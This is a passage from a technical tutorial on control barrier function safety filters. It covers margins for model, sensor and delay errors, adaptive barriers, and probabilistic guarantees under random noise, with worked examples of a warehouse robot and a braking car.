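None of these tuning methods proves recursive feasibility without an assumption that the method does not itself guarantee. The braking-distance barrier at the start of this section has such a proof because full braking is always available and always ends safely. Liu and colleagues mention a family of methods that generalise this by building the safe set around a known backup manoeuvre. They object that a suitable manoeuvre may be hard to find in advance and that these methods assume input limits that are constant over time. For the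 car, constant limits would again mean a fixed b.

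## Adding margins for errors in the model and the sensors

A wrong braking figure or a sloping floor can push a machine out of its safe set even when the filter meets every requirement of its model. If the error has a known bound, so does the violation. The warehouse robot whose model left out a roll of 0.1 metres per step settled half a metre beyond the boundary and went no further, for reasons that a short derivation shows.

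Suppose the filter enforces dh/dt ≥ −γh according to its model, while the real dh/dt may be lower than the model's by up to δ. The real system then obeys only

dh/dt ≥ −γh − δ

Let z = h + δ/γ. Because δ/γ is constant, dz/dt ≥ −γz, which is the ordinary barrier condition applied to z. A system that starts in the safe set therefore keeps z at or above zero, so h never falls below −δ/γ. With δ = 0.5 m/s, the system can end up 1 metre outside the set if γ = 0.5 per second, or 0.25 metres outside if γ = 2 per second. The robot's half metre is δ/γ with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2.

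Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, proved a general form of this result. A system with the property they call *input-to-state safety* may leave the safe set, but it stays in a slightly larger one whose size depends on the disturbance. They mention lane-keeping systems that crossed narrow lane limits because of small sensing errors, and flying robots that collided because of delays. Engineers usually added a buffer in such cases but had no way to calculate how large it needed to be.

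The bound δ must also hold outside the safe set, as an example from Kolathaya and Ames shows. The system dx/dt = −x + x²u must keep x at or below 2. With u = 0, x decays and the system is safe. But if a disturbance starts adding 1 to u when x = 2, solving the equation shows that x reaches infinity after 0.69 units of time. The dynamics multiply the disturbance by x², so its effect grows with x and no fixed δ bounds it. Kolathaya and Ames add a correction of −x² to the input, which keeps x below 2.25 under the same disturbance.

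A larger γ reduces the violation but makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. In discrete time, γ cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible violation is at least the error of a single step.

To restore the original guarantee, the designer requires more of the model:

dh/dt ≥ −γh + δ

If the real dh/dt falls short by at most δ, it still satisfies the ordinary condition. The right-hand side equals −γ(h − δ/γ), so this margin has the same effect as moving the boundary inwards by δ/γ. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, a robot with a perfect model stops 1 metre short of a boundary that it could safely have reached. Between two shelves, it needs at least 2 metres of free width to satisfy the conditions for both shelves. It must also be able to drive away from the boundary at 0.5 m/s, because a slower robot could not counteract the error that the margin is meant to cover.

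If the real error is 0.8 m/s instead of 0.5, the robot can again leave the set, by up to (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6 metres. An operator can detect the larger error before that happens by logging the difference between the predicted and measured dh/dt. If the measured value is below the predicted one by more than δ, the assumption is wrong, even if the robot is far from any wall.

### Where the size of the margin comes from

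*Robust barriers* use a worst-case bound. The designer specifies which parameter values are possible, and the filter adds a margin for the largest harm any of them could do at the current state. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) simulates such a filter on a car that must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. The resistance to the car's motion was the sum of a constant term, a term proportional to speed and a term proportional to speed squared. The true coefficients were 7, 6 and 5, but the filter was given only an upper limit of 20 on the length of the vector they form. The car stayed at least 2.81 metres from the safety boundary, and 6.27 metres from it on average.

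Much of that distance comes from how the bound describes the uncertainty. It allows negative coefficients, so the filter guards against air resistance that pushes the car forwards, which is impossible. Kamaldar's formulas reproduce the 2.81 metres for steady driving at 10 m/s. The impossible case accounts for 2.19 metres of this, and the other 0.62 metres arise because the filter ignores the braking effect of real drag. Restricting the coefficients to positive values would have recovered most of the wasted space without any learning.

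A *disturbance observer* estimates the error while the system runs, by smoothing the difference between the measured change in the state and the change the model predicted. The filter includes this estimate in its model, so the margin has to cover only the remaining error. For a simple observer that corrects its error at a rate ℓ, the remaining error settles at or below the disturbance's fastest rate of change divided by ℓ. If the disturbance changes by at most 0.1 m/s each second and ℓ = 2 per second, a margin of 0.05 m/s is enough, and the boundary moves inwards by 10 centimetres instead of a metre.

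This saving depends on a limit on how fast the disturbance changes. Suppose the robot is resting 10 centimetres inside the boundary when a disturbance of 0.5 m/s suddenly starts. With γ = 0.5 and a policy that keeps pressing forward, the robot drifts about 6 centimetres past the boundary before the estimate catches up. This still violates the constraint, though by far less than the metre it could drift without any margin or observer.

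*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) adds an observer to the safety filter of a simulated drone whose flight controller includes a learned component. The paper combines all aerodynamic errors in one term and assumes bounds on its size and rate of change. This term includes errors in the effect of the rudder and other control surfaces, so it can change whenever those surfaces move. The assumed rate limit therefore restricts how abruptly the controller may move them, as well as how fast the air may change.

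A *Gaussian process* fits a curve to data on the model's past errors and predicts the mean and standard deviation of the error at every state. The filter corrects its model by the mean and uses a multiple of the standard deviation as its margin. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s at familiar speeds and 0.4 m/s at unfamiliar ones, a margin of two standard deviations is 0.2 m/s and 0.8 m/s respectively, so the robot is more cautious where it has less data. A margin of two standard deviations covers about 95% of errors at a single state, but covering every state of a run at once takes a wider margin.

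The band also depends on the designer's choice of *kernel*, the function that sets how similar the errors at neighbouring states are assumed to be. If the real error changes more sharply than the kernel allows, for instance at the edge of an icy patch, the band can be narrow and wrong. Old data can cause the same problem. After the robot's tyres wear down, thousands of measurements taken before the wear keep the band narrow around a value that is no longer correct.

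### Estimating the unknown parameter

If the form of the error is known except for a few parameters, the controller can estimate them. Researchers call the result an *adaptive barrier*, though Kim and colleagues note that the name also refers to methods that adjust the barrier condition rather than the model.

Suppose the warehouse floor slopes by an unknown constant amount, so that the robot rolls towards the wall at a speed w between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s. If u is the commanded speed towards the wall, dh/dt = −u − w. The filter stores an estimate of w and a bound on the estimate's error, which start at 0 and 0.5 m/s. It permits

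u ≤ γh − estimate − error bound

The robot then measures its actual speed and subtracts the commanded speed. If the result is 0.3 m/s, accurate to within 0.05 m/s, w must lie between 0.25 and 0.35. The new estimate is 0.3, the error bound falls to 0.05, and with γ = 0.5 the margin in distance shrinks from 1 metre to 10 centimetres. Discarding every parameter value that is inconsistent with the data in this way is called *set-membership identification*. Most adaptive controllers instead use an *update law*, an equation that continuously moves the estimate in the direction that reduces the prediction error.

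A single unknown parameter is easy to measure, but the effects of several can be hard to separate. Driving at constant speed is enough to measure a car's total resistance, but not to determine how much of it is rolling resistance and how much is drag. Convergence proofs therefore usually require *persistent excitation*, meaning that the motion keeps varying enough to tell all the parameters apart. A vehicle may never move that way in normal use. Many earlier adaptive barriers kept the system safe without persistent excitation but retained a large margin.

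#### An update law that grows cautious near the boundary

Kamaldar's method uses no explicit margin. It applies the barrier condition to the current estimate as if it were correct, and relies on the update law for safety. The proof adds three quantities into one "energy": a term that becomes infinite as h approaches zero, a measure of the distance from the goal, and the squared error of the parameter estimate. Kamaldar derives the update law so that the unknown error cancels out of the energy's rate of change. The energy can then grow only at a limited rate, so it stays finite over any finite time, and h can never reach zero.

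One term in this update law reduces the prediction error. A second term grows roughly as 1/h near the boundary and makes the estimate more pessimistic. For the robot, this second term raises the estimated roll as the wall gets close, regardless of the real slope, so safety does not depend on an accurate estimate. In the car-following simulation, the estimates never converged, but the car never crossed the boundary. Its distance from the boundary was 0.17 metres at the closest point and 0.53 metres on average.

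Kamaldar also proves that the adaptive filter permits every action the robust filter permits. But the result holds for any estimate in the allowed range, including a wrong one, so it does not show that the additional actions satisfy the true barrier condition.

In another simulation, a drone had to fly between two round pillars 0.4 metres apart in an unknown wind. The adaptive filter let it through, but the robust filter stopped it in front of the gap because its conditions conflicted, as they did with the obstacle and the lorry. At low speed in the middle of the gap, the robust conditions require a force of at least 1.04 newtons to the right and, at the same time, at least as much to the left. The designer had assumed a wind force of up to 3 newtons, while the real one was 1.8. Any bound below 1.96 newtons would have removed the conflict at that point.

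The proof assumes constant parameters that enter the dynamics linearly, a known bound on them, exact measurement of the state, a single barrier and unlimited inputs. The simulated drone had two barriers and limited thrust, so the proof doesn't cover it, and its success is evidence from one run. The clearances are also extremely small. In a third test, a robot moved around an obstacle with a radius of 4.5 metres, and Kamaldar gives its smallest h as 0.04 metres. But h is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius, so the actual gap was about 4 millimetres. With the robust filter, the smallest h was 0.42, a gap of less than 5 centimetres. On hardware, an ordinary position error would be enough to close either gap.

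#### A buffer that depends on the tracking error

Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, simulate a copy of the machine with ideal, fully known dynamics. An adaptive controller makes the real machine follow the copy, and the safety filter acts on the commands to the copy. The buffer keeps the copy's h at least as large as the difference between the copy's h and the real machine's h, so the real machine's h never falls below zero. For example, if the copy has h = 1 and the difference is at most 0.3, the real machine's h is at least 0.7.

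For a barrier whose first derivative contains the input, the buffer has the form

buffer = (error growth + parameter uncertainty × effect of the error) / (2 × h of the copy)

and it is zero if this value is negative. The numerator depends on the gap between machine and copy and on the farthest parameter value still considered possible. Dividing by h makes the buffer react more strongly when the copy is close to the boundary.

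Fisher and colleagues claim near-zero conservatism without any condition on excitation, because the machine can follow the copy without learning the true parameters. The controller has to cancel only the parameters' combined effect on the path the machine takes, so the tracking error goes to zero even if the estimates are wrong. The buffer disappears along with the tracking error, leaving only a constant margin that the designer can make as small as desired. This claim is about the long run, however, and the machine may still keep well away from the boundary while it adapts.

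They tested the method on a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper, with a target that moved into a round pillar. The spring's true stiffness was 1 N/m, the first estimate was 2, and the designer allowed anything from 0 to 3. Two earlier adaptive barriers kept the mass safe, but at a distance from the pillar that depended on the width of the allowed ranges. The error-based buffer let the mass get much closer.

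When the value of the mass is unknown, the effect of each command is also uncertain. Fisher and colleagues then shift gradually from a filter for the ideal dynamics, used far from the boundary, to one for the worst case, used close to it. This brought the mass even closer to the pillar, but the command began to jitter after about 12 seconds. The controller updates its command 100 times a second, and the mass could cross the whole zone where the filters blend between one update and the next. Adding set-membership identification reduced the jitter and, in all but one of the compared methods, brought the mass closer to the pillar.

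The theory assumes that the uncertain forces act through the same channels as the inputs, so the actuators can cancel them. It also requires exact measurement of the full state and leaves input limits to future work. The lack of input limits is a serious gap for the braking car, since no adaptation can produce 6 m/s² of braking on a road that allows only 3.5 m/s².

### When a parameter jumps

Both adaptive methods assume constant parameters, but a robot's mass changes suddenly when it picks up a crate. This may invalidate the safety guarantee, depending on which step of the proof uses the assumption.

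The safety step in Fisher and colleagues' proof requires only that the current parameter lie in the allowed set. The proof uses the assumption that the parameter is constant to show that the tracking error, and with it the buffer, goes to zero. If the parameter jumps to another value in the set, the buffer should therefore grow again while the controller adapts. However, the proof also uses a bound on the tracking error to show that the filter's commands stay finite, and each jump can raise that bound. Fisher and colleagues do not prove safety for changing parameters.

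In Kamaldar's proof, a jump within the allowed range raises the energy by a finite amount and leaves h unchanged. The argument that h never reaches zero therefore applies again after the jump, and the machine formally stays in the safe set. But each additional unit of energy divides the guaranteed minimum of h by about 2.7. With the settings of the car-following example, a jump from one end of the range to the other can add 8 units, which divides the guaranteed clearance by about 3,000. Kamaldar leaves even slowly changing parameters to future work.

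Set-membership identification is the part most vulnerable to a change in the parameter. Once the robot has narrowed w to between 0.25 and 0.35 m/s, a change to 0.45 leaves the estimate off by 0.15, while the margin covers only 0.05. With γ = 0.5, the robot can end up 20 centimetres outside the safe set, even though the new value is well within the original range. Fisher and colleagues state that the method applies only to parameters that never change. A designer who expects changes can widen the range again, either at a fixed rate or whenever a measurement is inconsistent with it, but the robot then loses some of the space it had gained by learning.

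### Errors in the sensors

So far the filter has known exactly where the machine is. Suppose instead that its estimate of the state is off by up to e, and that h changes by at most L per unit of state (L is a *Lipschitz constant*). The real h can then be lower than the computed one by as much as L·e, so the designer must demand

h(estimate) ≥ L·e

For the warehouse robot, L is 1, so a position error of 10 centimetres requires a margin of 10 centimetres. The braking car's barrier, gap − v²/(2b), is more sensitive because it contains the square of the speed. At 20 m/s with b = 6 m/s², a speed error of 0.5 m/s changes the stopping distance by 1.7 metres, while a distance error of 0.5 metres changes h by 0.5 metres. At 30 m/s, the same speed error changes the stopping distance by 2.5 metres.

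The filter computes h from the faulty estimate, so the logged values can satisfy h ≥ 0 throughout a run in which the car was outside the safe set. Detecting this failure requires an independent measurement, such as one from a surveyed track or a motion-capture system.

The estimate also affects the choice of action, because the filter evaluates every term of the barrier condition at the wrong state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derive a margin for this:

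dh/dt at the estimate ≥ −γ h(estimate) + e (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ ‖u‖)

L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the part of dh/dt that does not depend on the action, L₂ is that of γh, and L₃ is that of the action's effect on dh/dt. The last term grows with the size of the action, ‖u‖, because an error in the estimated state also causes an error in the action's predicted effect. This term turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is still convex and fast to solve.

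The same term can make larger actions useless. Suppose each unit of action raises dh/dt by 1 according to the estimate. If e·L₃ = 0.3, an action of size 2 is guaranteed to raise dh/dt by only 1.4. If e·L₃ = 1.2, the same action might reduce dh/dt by 0.4. In such states, the filter can certify safety only if the machine would satisfy the stricter condition without any action, so better sensors would improve safety more than stronger motors.

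Dean and colleagues developed the method for systems in which a learned program estimates the state from camera images, and tested it on a simulated Segway. They assume that the error in this estimate has a known bound, which may vary from one measurement to the next. That bound comes from data, so it may not hold for an image unlike those in the data. They also assume that each measurement determines the state uniquely and that the same state always produces the same measurement. A single image does not show speed, so meeting the first of these assumptions requires other sensors or several images.

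*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) applies the approach to a real Segway that estimates its state with an onboard stereo camera. It combines the margin with a safe set built around a backup manoeuvre, so the filter has a safe action to fall back on. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) proposes a barrier that lets a designer construct the controller without knowing the size of the error. This avoids relying on an error estimate that could be wrong, but no controller can keep a machine inside a boundary if its sensor errors have no limit.

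### Delay

A delay makes a correct measurement out of date. At 20 m/s, a car travels 4 metres in the 0.2 seconds between the camera image and the response of the brakes. The designer can subtract this distance from the barrier:

h = gap − v²/(2b) − 0.2v

With b = 6 m/s², the boundary moves from 33.3 to 37.3 metres before the obstacle. This is enough only if the car does not speed up before the brakes respond. If commands already sent to the engine accelerate it at 2 m/s², it reaches 20.4 m/s by then, and its stopping distance grows by 1.35 metres. In total, the delay then adds about 5.4 metres.

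The car still travels about 4 metres before the brakes respond, but with prediction the designer doesn't have to assume the worst about the commands already sent. The filter can use those commands and the model to predict the car's state when the next command takes effect, and apply the barrier condition to that state. The margin then has to cover only the prediction error. If the model's value for the car's speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s, the predicted position is off by 10 centimetres after 0.2 seconds, and the wrong speed also affects the stopping distance. The delay must also be known. If it is sometimes 0.3 seconds because the computer is busy, the car travels another 2 metres that neither the prediction nor the margin includes.

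Delay also weakens the adaptive methods. Kamaldar's update law needs the rate of change of the state, which a digital controller usually obtains by comparing successive measurements. Kamaldar notes that this signal is sampled and delayed, and that the estimates converge more slowly as either effect grows.

A real car needs several of these margins together. A delay of 0.2 seconds, a speed error of 0.5 m/s and a distance error of 0.5 metres add about 6.3 metres to the 33.3 metres the car needs at 20 m/s. This sum assumes that every error takes its worst value at the same moment. A designer who thinks that is too unlikely to plan for needs to know how probable the errors are, and bounds alone don't give those probabilities.

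## Random disturbances and the probability of leaving the safe set

The margins in the last section all depend on knowing the largest possible error, but many disturbances have no upper limit. Engineers usually model gusts, wheel slip and sensor noise with the normal (Gaussian) distribution, which gives errors of any size some probability. Suppose gusts shift the warehouse robot by a random distance with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres at each step, and the controller, which acts ten times a second, returns it to the same spot each time. If that spot is 0.3 metres inside the boundary, a gust pushes the robot across about once every 74 seconds. At 0.5 metres, this happens about once every four days, or about once an hour in a fleet of a hundred robots. No margin reduces the rate to zero, so a designer normally has to accept some probability of leaving the safe set and state the time period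 it covers.

### A theorem that promised certainty

The usual model of noise in continuous time is *Brownian motion*, a jagged random path whose change over any period of length t is normally distributed with mean zero and variance t. For systems with this noise, Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, replaced dh/dt in the barrier condition with the *expected* rate of change of h and required it to be at least −h. Clark claimed to prove that a system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies this condition stays there forever with probability one.

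The claim concerned *zeroing* barriers, the kind used so far, which are so called because h falls to zero at the boundary. The claim was attractive because the condition does not require extreme inputs, and at least five later papers relied on it.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a conflicting result in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*. They derived only a finite-time bound on the probability of staying safe with such barriers, and the bound shrinks as the period grows. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, pointed out the contradiction and gave a counterexample. Suppose the warehouse robot stands exactly on the boundary and the policy commands it forward. The filter cancels the forward motion but not the noise, so the next gust is as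 likely to push the robot out as in.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) later showed that both the theorem and its proof were invalid. Clark was also the sole author of the original paper. The 2023 paper's toy example is pure Brownian motion with no control and h(x) = x, so the safe set is x ≥ 0. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But a path that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of reaching zero within one unit of time and a 92% chance within 100 units. Over unlimited time, it reaches and crosses zero with probability one.

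The flaw is in the induction in Clark's proof, which divides time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level. The proof shows that h stays above a simpler comparison process on the first interval, then on the second, and so on. This covers the whole future only if the crossing times go to infinity. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses it infinitely often within any period, however short. So and colleagues prove that in the toy example all the crossing times after the start coincide with probability one, so the induction can take infinitely many steps without getting past that moment.

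Reasoning from the deterministic case fails because noise and control scale differently with time. Over a short period t, a controller moves the system by an amount proportional to t, while Brownian noise moves it by an amount proportional to √t. If the two effects are equal over a hundredth of a second, the effect of noise is ten times that of control over a ten-thousandth. Noise therefore outweighs any control of limited strength when the system is close enough to the boundary.

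### How hard the controller must push

The reciprocal barrier, which grows to infinity at the boundary, does keep the system safe with probability one. Clark's proof of this used the same crossing argument, and So and colleagues could neither complete it nor find a counterexample to the result. They wrote a new proof that avoids counting crossings by using *local time*, a measure of how long a random path spends at a level. It shows that over any finite period, the probability that the barrier B exceeds a given value approaches zero as that value rises. Since B is infinite at the boundary, the system reaches the boundary with probability zero.

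For B = 1/h, the condition becomes a demand on h itself. Near the boundary, h must rise at an expected rate of about

s²/h

where s is the strength of the noise. If s is 0.1 metres per square root of a second, the robot must retreat at 0.1 m/s when it is 10 centimetres inside the boundary, at 1 m/s when it is 1 centimetre inside and at 10 m/s when it is 1 millimetre inside. No motor can do this all the way to the boundary. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a one-dimensional system that must stay below x = 1. Without noise, a reciprocal barrier requires an input of only about −1 at the boundary, but with noise the required input is unlimited.

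Unlimited inputs do not guarantee safety either. So and colleagues consider pushes proportional to s²/h^p and show that whether the system can reach the boundary depends on how fast the push grows near it. If p is below 1, as with a push of 1/√h, the system can still reach the boundary even though the push becomes infinite there. If p is above 1, the system never reaches it. At p = 1, a push of s²/(2h) is just enough to keep the system from the boundary, so the reciprocal condition requires twice the minimum.

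Nishimura and Hoshino also consider a machine with limited inputs. In their first example, taking the units as metres and seconds, the noise has strength 0.1 and the top speed is 1 m/s. Within about 1 centimetre of the boundary, the filter drives the machine away at full speed. Inside this strip, exp(−200h) does not grow on average, and it equals 1 at the boundary, so the chance of reaching the boundary is at most the starting value of exp(−200h). This value is 13.8% at the edge of the strip, so they conclude that the machine stays safe for all time with a probability of at least 86.2%.

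However, the proof in this version, dated September 2022, covers the machine only until it next leaves the strip on either side, so the 86.2% applies to one approach to the boundary and is a poor guide to the risk over a long run. The policy in the simulation keeps pushing the machine towards the boundary, so it repeatedly returns to the strip and risks crossing each time. With the simulation's settings, the standard first-passage formula gives an average of only about 37 seconds before a machine that starts 10 centimetres inside the boundary crosses it.

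### Bounds over a limited number of steps

A digital controller with normally distributed noise cannot achieve probability one at all, because it holds each input for a whole step and any step can bring a large enough gust. The usual replacement covers a limited number of steps, K. Suppose that h never exceeds a maximum M, and that at every safe state the filter ensures

E[h(next)] ≥ a·h(now), with a = 1 − γ

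Let P_k(x) be the probability that a system at state x stays safe for k more steps. Then P_k(x) ≥ a^k h(x)/M at every safe state. For k = 0 this is true because the probability is 1 and h/M is at most 1. If it is true for k steps, it follows for one more:

P_{k+1}(x) = E[P_k(next), counted as 0 if the next state is unsafe] ≥ a^k E[h(next)]/M ≥ a^(k+1) h(x)/M

The first inequality holds because h is negative in unsafe states, so including them can only lower the average. The second is the filter's condition. Therefore

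P(leaving within K steps) ≤ 1 − a^K h(start)/M

If a = 0.99 and the system starts at the maximum, the probability of leaving the safe set is at most 9.6% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 99.996%, which is too high to be useful. With the decay rate of γ = 0.2 used in the earlier examples, the bound is 89% over 10 steps.

The continuous-time bound from Wang and colleagues has the same shape. The probability of staying safe for a time T is at least (h(start)/M)·e^(−γT). (Their printed exponent contains M in place of γ. This looks like a misprint, since it would make the probability depend on whether h is in metres or centimetres.)

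Wang and colleagues also propose requiring that the expected value of h never fall, which corresponds to a = 1 and removes K from the bound. But in a bounded safe set, this condition cannot hold where h is at its maximum, because noise there can only lower h. If a designer enforces the condition only near the boundary, the machine can return there repeatedly, and the bound again covers only a single approach.

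These bounds are often far too pessimistic because they do not depend on the size of the noise. Suppose the robot starts 5 metres inside the boundary in a hall where h cannot exceed 6 metres, with gusts of standard deviation 0.1 metres, a = 0.99 and a policy that always moves toward the boundary as fast as the filter allows. The bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within 100 steps is 69%, but a direct calculation with the normal distribution shows that the true probability is below 0.6%.

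*Freedman's inequality*, a result from probability theory that Cosner and colleagues have applied to discrete-time barriers, takes the size of the noise into account. It limits the chance that a sum of random errors, each zero on average given the past, ever reaches a level λ:

P ≤ exp( −λ² / (2(V + Rλ/3)) )

Freedman's inequality requires two more numbers from the designer. V is a limit on the total variance of the errors, and R is a limit on how far a single step can push h below its expected value. Normally distributed noise has no such R, but if gusts never push the robot more than 0.3 metres in a step, the inequality limits its chance of leaving the safe set within 100 steps to at most 6.7%. (Here λ is 1.83 metres, what remains of the initial 5 metres after 100 steps of decay.) With gusts capped this way, the robot could also aim for a point at least 0.3 metres inside the boundary at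 every step and never leave. The inequality is therefore most useful when a machine lacks the space or the force to keep a worst-case margin.

### Filters that constrain the risk of the next step

A condition on the expected value of h treats a narrow spread of outcomes and a wide one alike. Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames, in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty* (2022), replace the expectation with a risk measure. For CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of cases, their *risk control barrier function* requires

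CVaR(h(next)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

Here the worst cases are the lowest values of h. With α = 1, this reduces to the expected-value condition. For normal noise, the average of the worst 1% lies 2.665 standard deviations below the mean. If gusts have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the filter therefore adds a margin of 0.2665 metres per step at α = 0.01. With γ = 0.2, a robot that keeps trying to move forward settles around 0.2665/0.2 = 1.33 metres inside the boundary. The expected-value condition adds no margin, so the robot stays near the boundary and spends about half its time outside the safe set.

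Singletary and colleagues prove that the step-by-step risk of h at any later step t, judged from the start, is at least (1 − γ)^t h(start), and so never negative. This guarantee covers the risk measure, not the probability of staying in the set. A designer can derive a probability for a single step, since CVaR can be non-negative only if fewer than a fraction α of outcomes are unsafe. At α = 0.01, the chance of leaving is then below 1% per step, but this alone still allows a chance of up to 63% over 100 steps. The robot that settles 1.33 metres inside the set has a tiny chance of leaving, so most of its protection comes from the margin that the condition creates, and the formal guarantee reflects little of it.

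The filter was tested on a simulated cart that balances a pole and must not pass a given position. The barrier combines the cart's position with its speed, much like the car's braking barrier. With no filter, the cart drove well past the limit. With the expected-value filter, it often violated the constraint. With the CVaR filter at α = 0.01, it stayed safe throughout. Each step took about 0.7 milliseconds to compute. The published comparison shows one example trajectory per filter, so it illustrates the difference but gives no failure rate.

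A second version of the condition brings a system back from outside the safe set. In the test, h started at −0.2 and became positive after 0.08 seconds. Singletary and colleagues compare this with a theoretical limit of 0.37 seconds, but their formula gives the limit in time steps, not seconds, so the limit is a single step.

### A barrier learned by reinforcement learning

Singletary and colleagues assume that the designer already has a suitable h, whereas Lederer, Noorani and colleagues learn one in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2025). The paper extends their 2023 conference paper, which dealt only with random noise.

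The designer first chooses a cost that is at least some positive amount in every unsafe state. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy whose only aim is to keep future costs low. Let V(x) be the expected discounted sum of those costs from state x. The designer finds a threshold V_out such that every state with V at or below it is safe, so V_out − V(x) can serve as the barrier function. While the machine runs, the safety filter requires

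(1/θ) log E[ exp(θ·V(next)) ] ≤ V_in

where V_in is a stricter threshold, below V_out. The left-hand side is the entropic risk measure with aversion θ.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. The quantity exp(θ(V(next) − V_out)) is always positive and exceeds 1 whenever the next state is beyond the outer threshold, so the chance of that event is at most the quantity's average. The filter's condition limits that average, which gives

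P(leaving in one step) ≤ exp( −θ(V_out − V_in) )

With θ = 1 and a gap of 5 between the thresholds, the chance of leaving the safe set is at most 0.67% per step, or 49% over 100 steps. Doubling θ lowers these bounds to 0.0045% and 0.45%, if the machine can still satisfy the constraint. A higher θ also raises the risk on the left-hand side of the constraint, and above some value of θ no action satisfies it for any threshold. Lederer and colleagues mention that this is known as "neurotic breakdown" in the literature on risk-sensitive control.

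Below that value, the filter always has a permitted action, because the backup policy's action satisfies the constraint. Many of the filters in earlier sections have no proof that a permitted action always exists. The proof for this filter assumes that some policy can reduce the cost fast enough, and that the learned V is accurate or the designer has allowed for its error.

If the designer knows only a bound on the disturbance, Lederer and colleagues tighten the threshold to cover the worst case. The only remaining uncertainty is in the model, which does not change from step to step, so the guarantee can hold for all time. However, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set is multiplied by the number of grid points needed to cover the set. For a six-dimensional set 10 units across and a grid tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives about 3.4 trillion points. The exponent must then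 exceed 29 before the probability bound falls below 100%.

In the main experiment, Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, earned rewards for speed but had to stay below a speed limit of 2. Its body mass varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. The backup policy's cost function encouraged the runner to move backwards, as far from the speed limit as possible. Lederer and colleagues tested θ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with a range of thresholds, averaging five runs of 100 steps for each setting. A higher θ or a lower threshold led to fewer violations and less reward, as the theory predicts. A filter that planned ten steps ahead had about as many violations as the cautious settings but earned less reward.

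However, the experiment does not test the probability bound. The bound assumes that the condition always holds, but the filter enforced the condition through a penalty so that the robot could recover after a violation. The values of θ were also small. At θ = 0.1, a bound of 1% per step needs a gap of 46 between the thresholds, but the experiment varied the inner threshold by only 10.

A smaller simulation shows the risk measure's effect more clearly. A vehicle had to pass a round obstacle, and the filter's model was uncertain only in the vertical direction. A uniformly stricter threshold kept the vehicle far from the obstacle in every direction. With θ = 10, the filter kept that distance above and below the obstacle but let the vehicle pass close at the sides, where the uncertainty hardly affected its distance from the obstacle.

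### When the noise differs from the assumption

Each of these filters takes the noise distribution as given, which makes the distribution itself a fixed constraint. Singletary and colleagues use a finite list of possible disturbances, each with a known, constant probability that does not depend on the state, the action or earlier disturbances. Lederer and colleagues allow the distribution to depend on the state, but the designer must still know it. Nishimura and Hoshino prove that their bound improves if the real noise is weaker than assumed, but this result does not cover the dangerous case, in which the noise is stronger.

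The table shows the effect of noise with twice the assumed standard deviation. The figures follow from the formulas above, and the last two rows treat V(next) as normal with an assumed standard deviation of 1.

| Filter and quantity | Noise as assumed | Noise twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal barrier, unlimited inputs: chance of ever leaving | 0 | above 0 |
| Full speed away from the boundary: bound for one approach from 1 cm | 13.8% | 61% |
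| CVaR at α = 0.01: chance of leaving in one step from the boundary | 0.39% | 9.1% |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1, gap of 5: bound for one step | 0.67% | 3.0% |
| Entropic risk, θ = 2, gap of 5: bound for one step | 0.0045% | 1.8% |

The reciprocal barrier requires twice the necessary push, so its guarantee holds for noise up to √2 times the assumed strength and fails beyond that. With the entropic measure, the more cautious setting still gives the smaller bound, but that bound is too optimistic by a factor of about 400, compared with 4.5 for θ = 1. High values of θ give great weight to extreme outcomes, about which the designer has the least data.

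Rare events can be missing from that data. Suppose one step in a thousand brings a gust of 2 metres, perhaps because someone opens a loading door. A set of 500 measurements has a 61% chance of containing no such gust. If the designer builds the list of disturbances from that set, the gust gets a probability of zero, and no choice of α will make the filter allow for it. The robot that settled 1.33 metres inside the boundary then leaves the safe set about once every 100 seconds. In the Half-Cheetah test, Lederer and colleagues estimated the risk from 100 sampled environments. An event with a probability of one in a thousand is absent from about 90% of samples of that size.

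Errors may also persist from one step to the next. If ten gusts are independent and each shifts the robot with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the total shift has a standard deviation of 0.32 metres. If the wind holds steady for a whole second, the ten shifts are identical and the standard deviation is 1 metre. A histogram of single-step errors looks the same in both cases. Similarly, a robot that is heavier than expected is heavier at every step, so multiplying the probabilities of individual steps, as Lederer and colleagues do, can give the wrong overall probability.

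An operator can find some of these faults before an accident by logging each prediction error. If the assumed distribution is right, about 10 errors in 1,000 steps should exceed its 99th percentile, and 20 would be strong evidence against it. Long runs of errors with the same sign indicate that the disturbances are not independent. Neither check reveals much about rare, extreme errors. To support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the probability of an exit is at most 0.0045% per step, the operator needs about 66,000 independent steps without one. That takes nearly two hours at ten steps a second, and the wind must not change during that time.

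## Training a policy with the safety filter in place

In the earlier examples, the warehouse robot kept trying to move towards the wall while the filter held it back. A policy learns to stop doing this only if its training discourages it, which depends on how the designer combines the filter with the learning algorithm.

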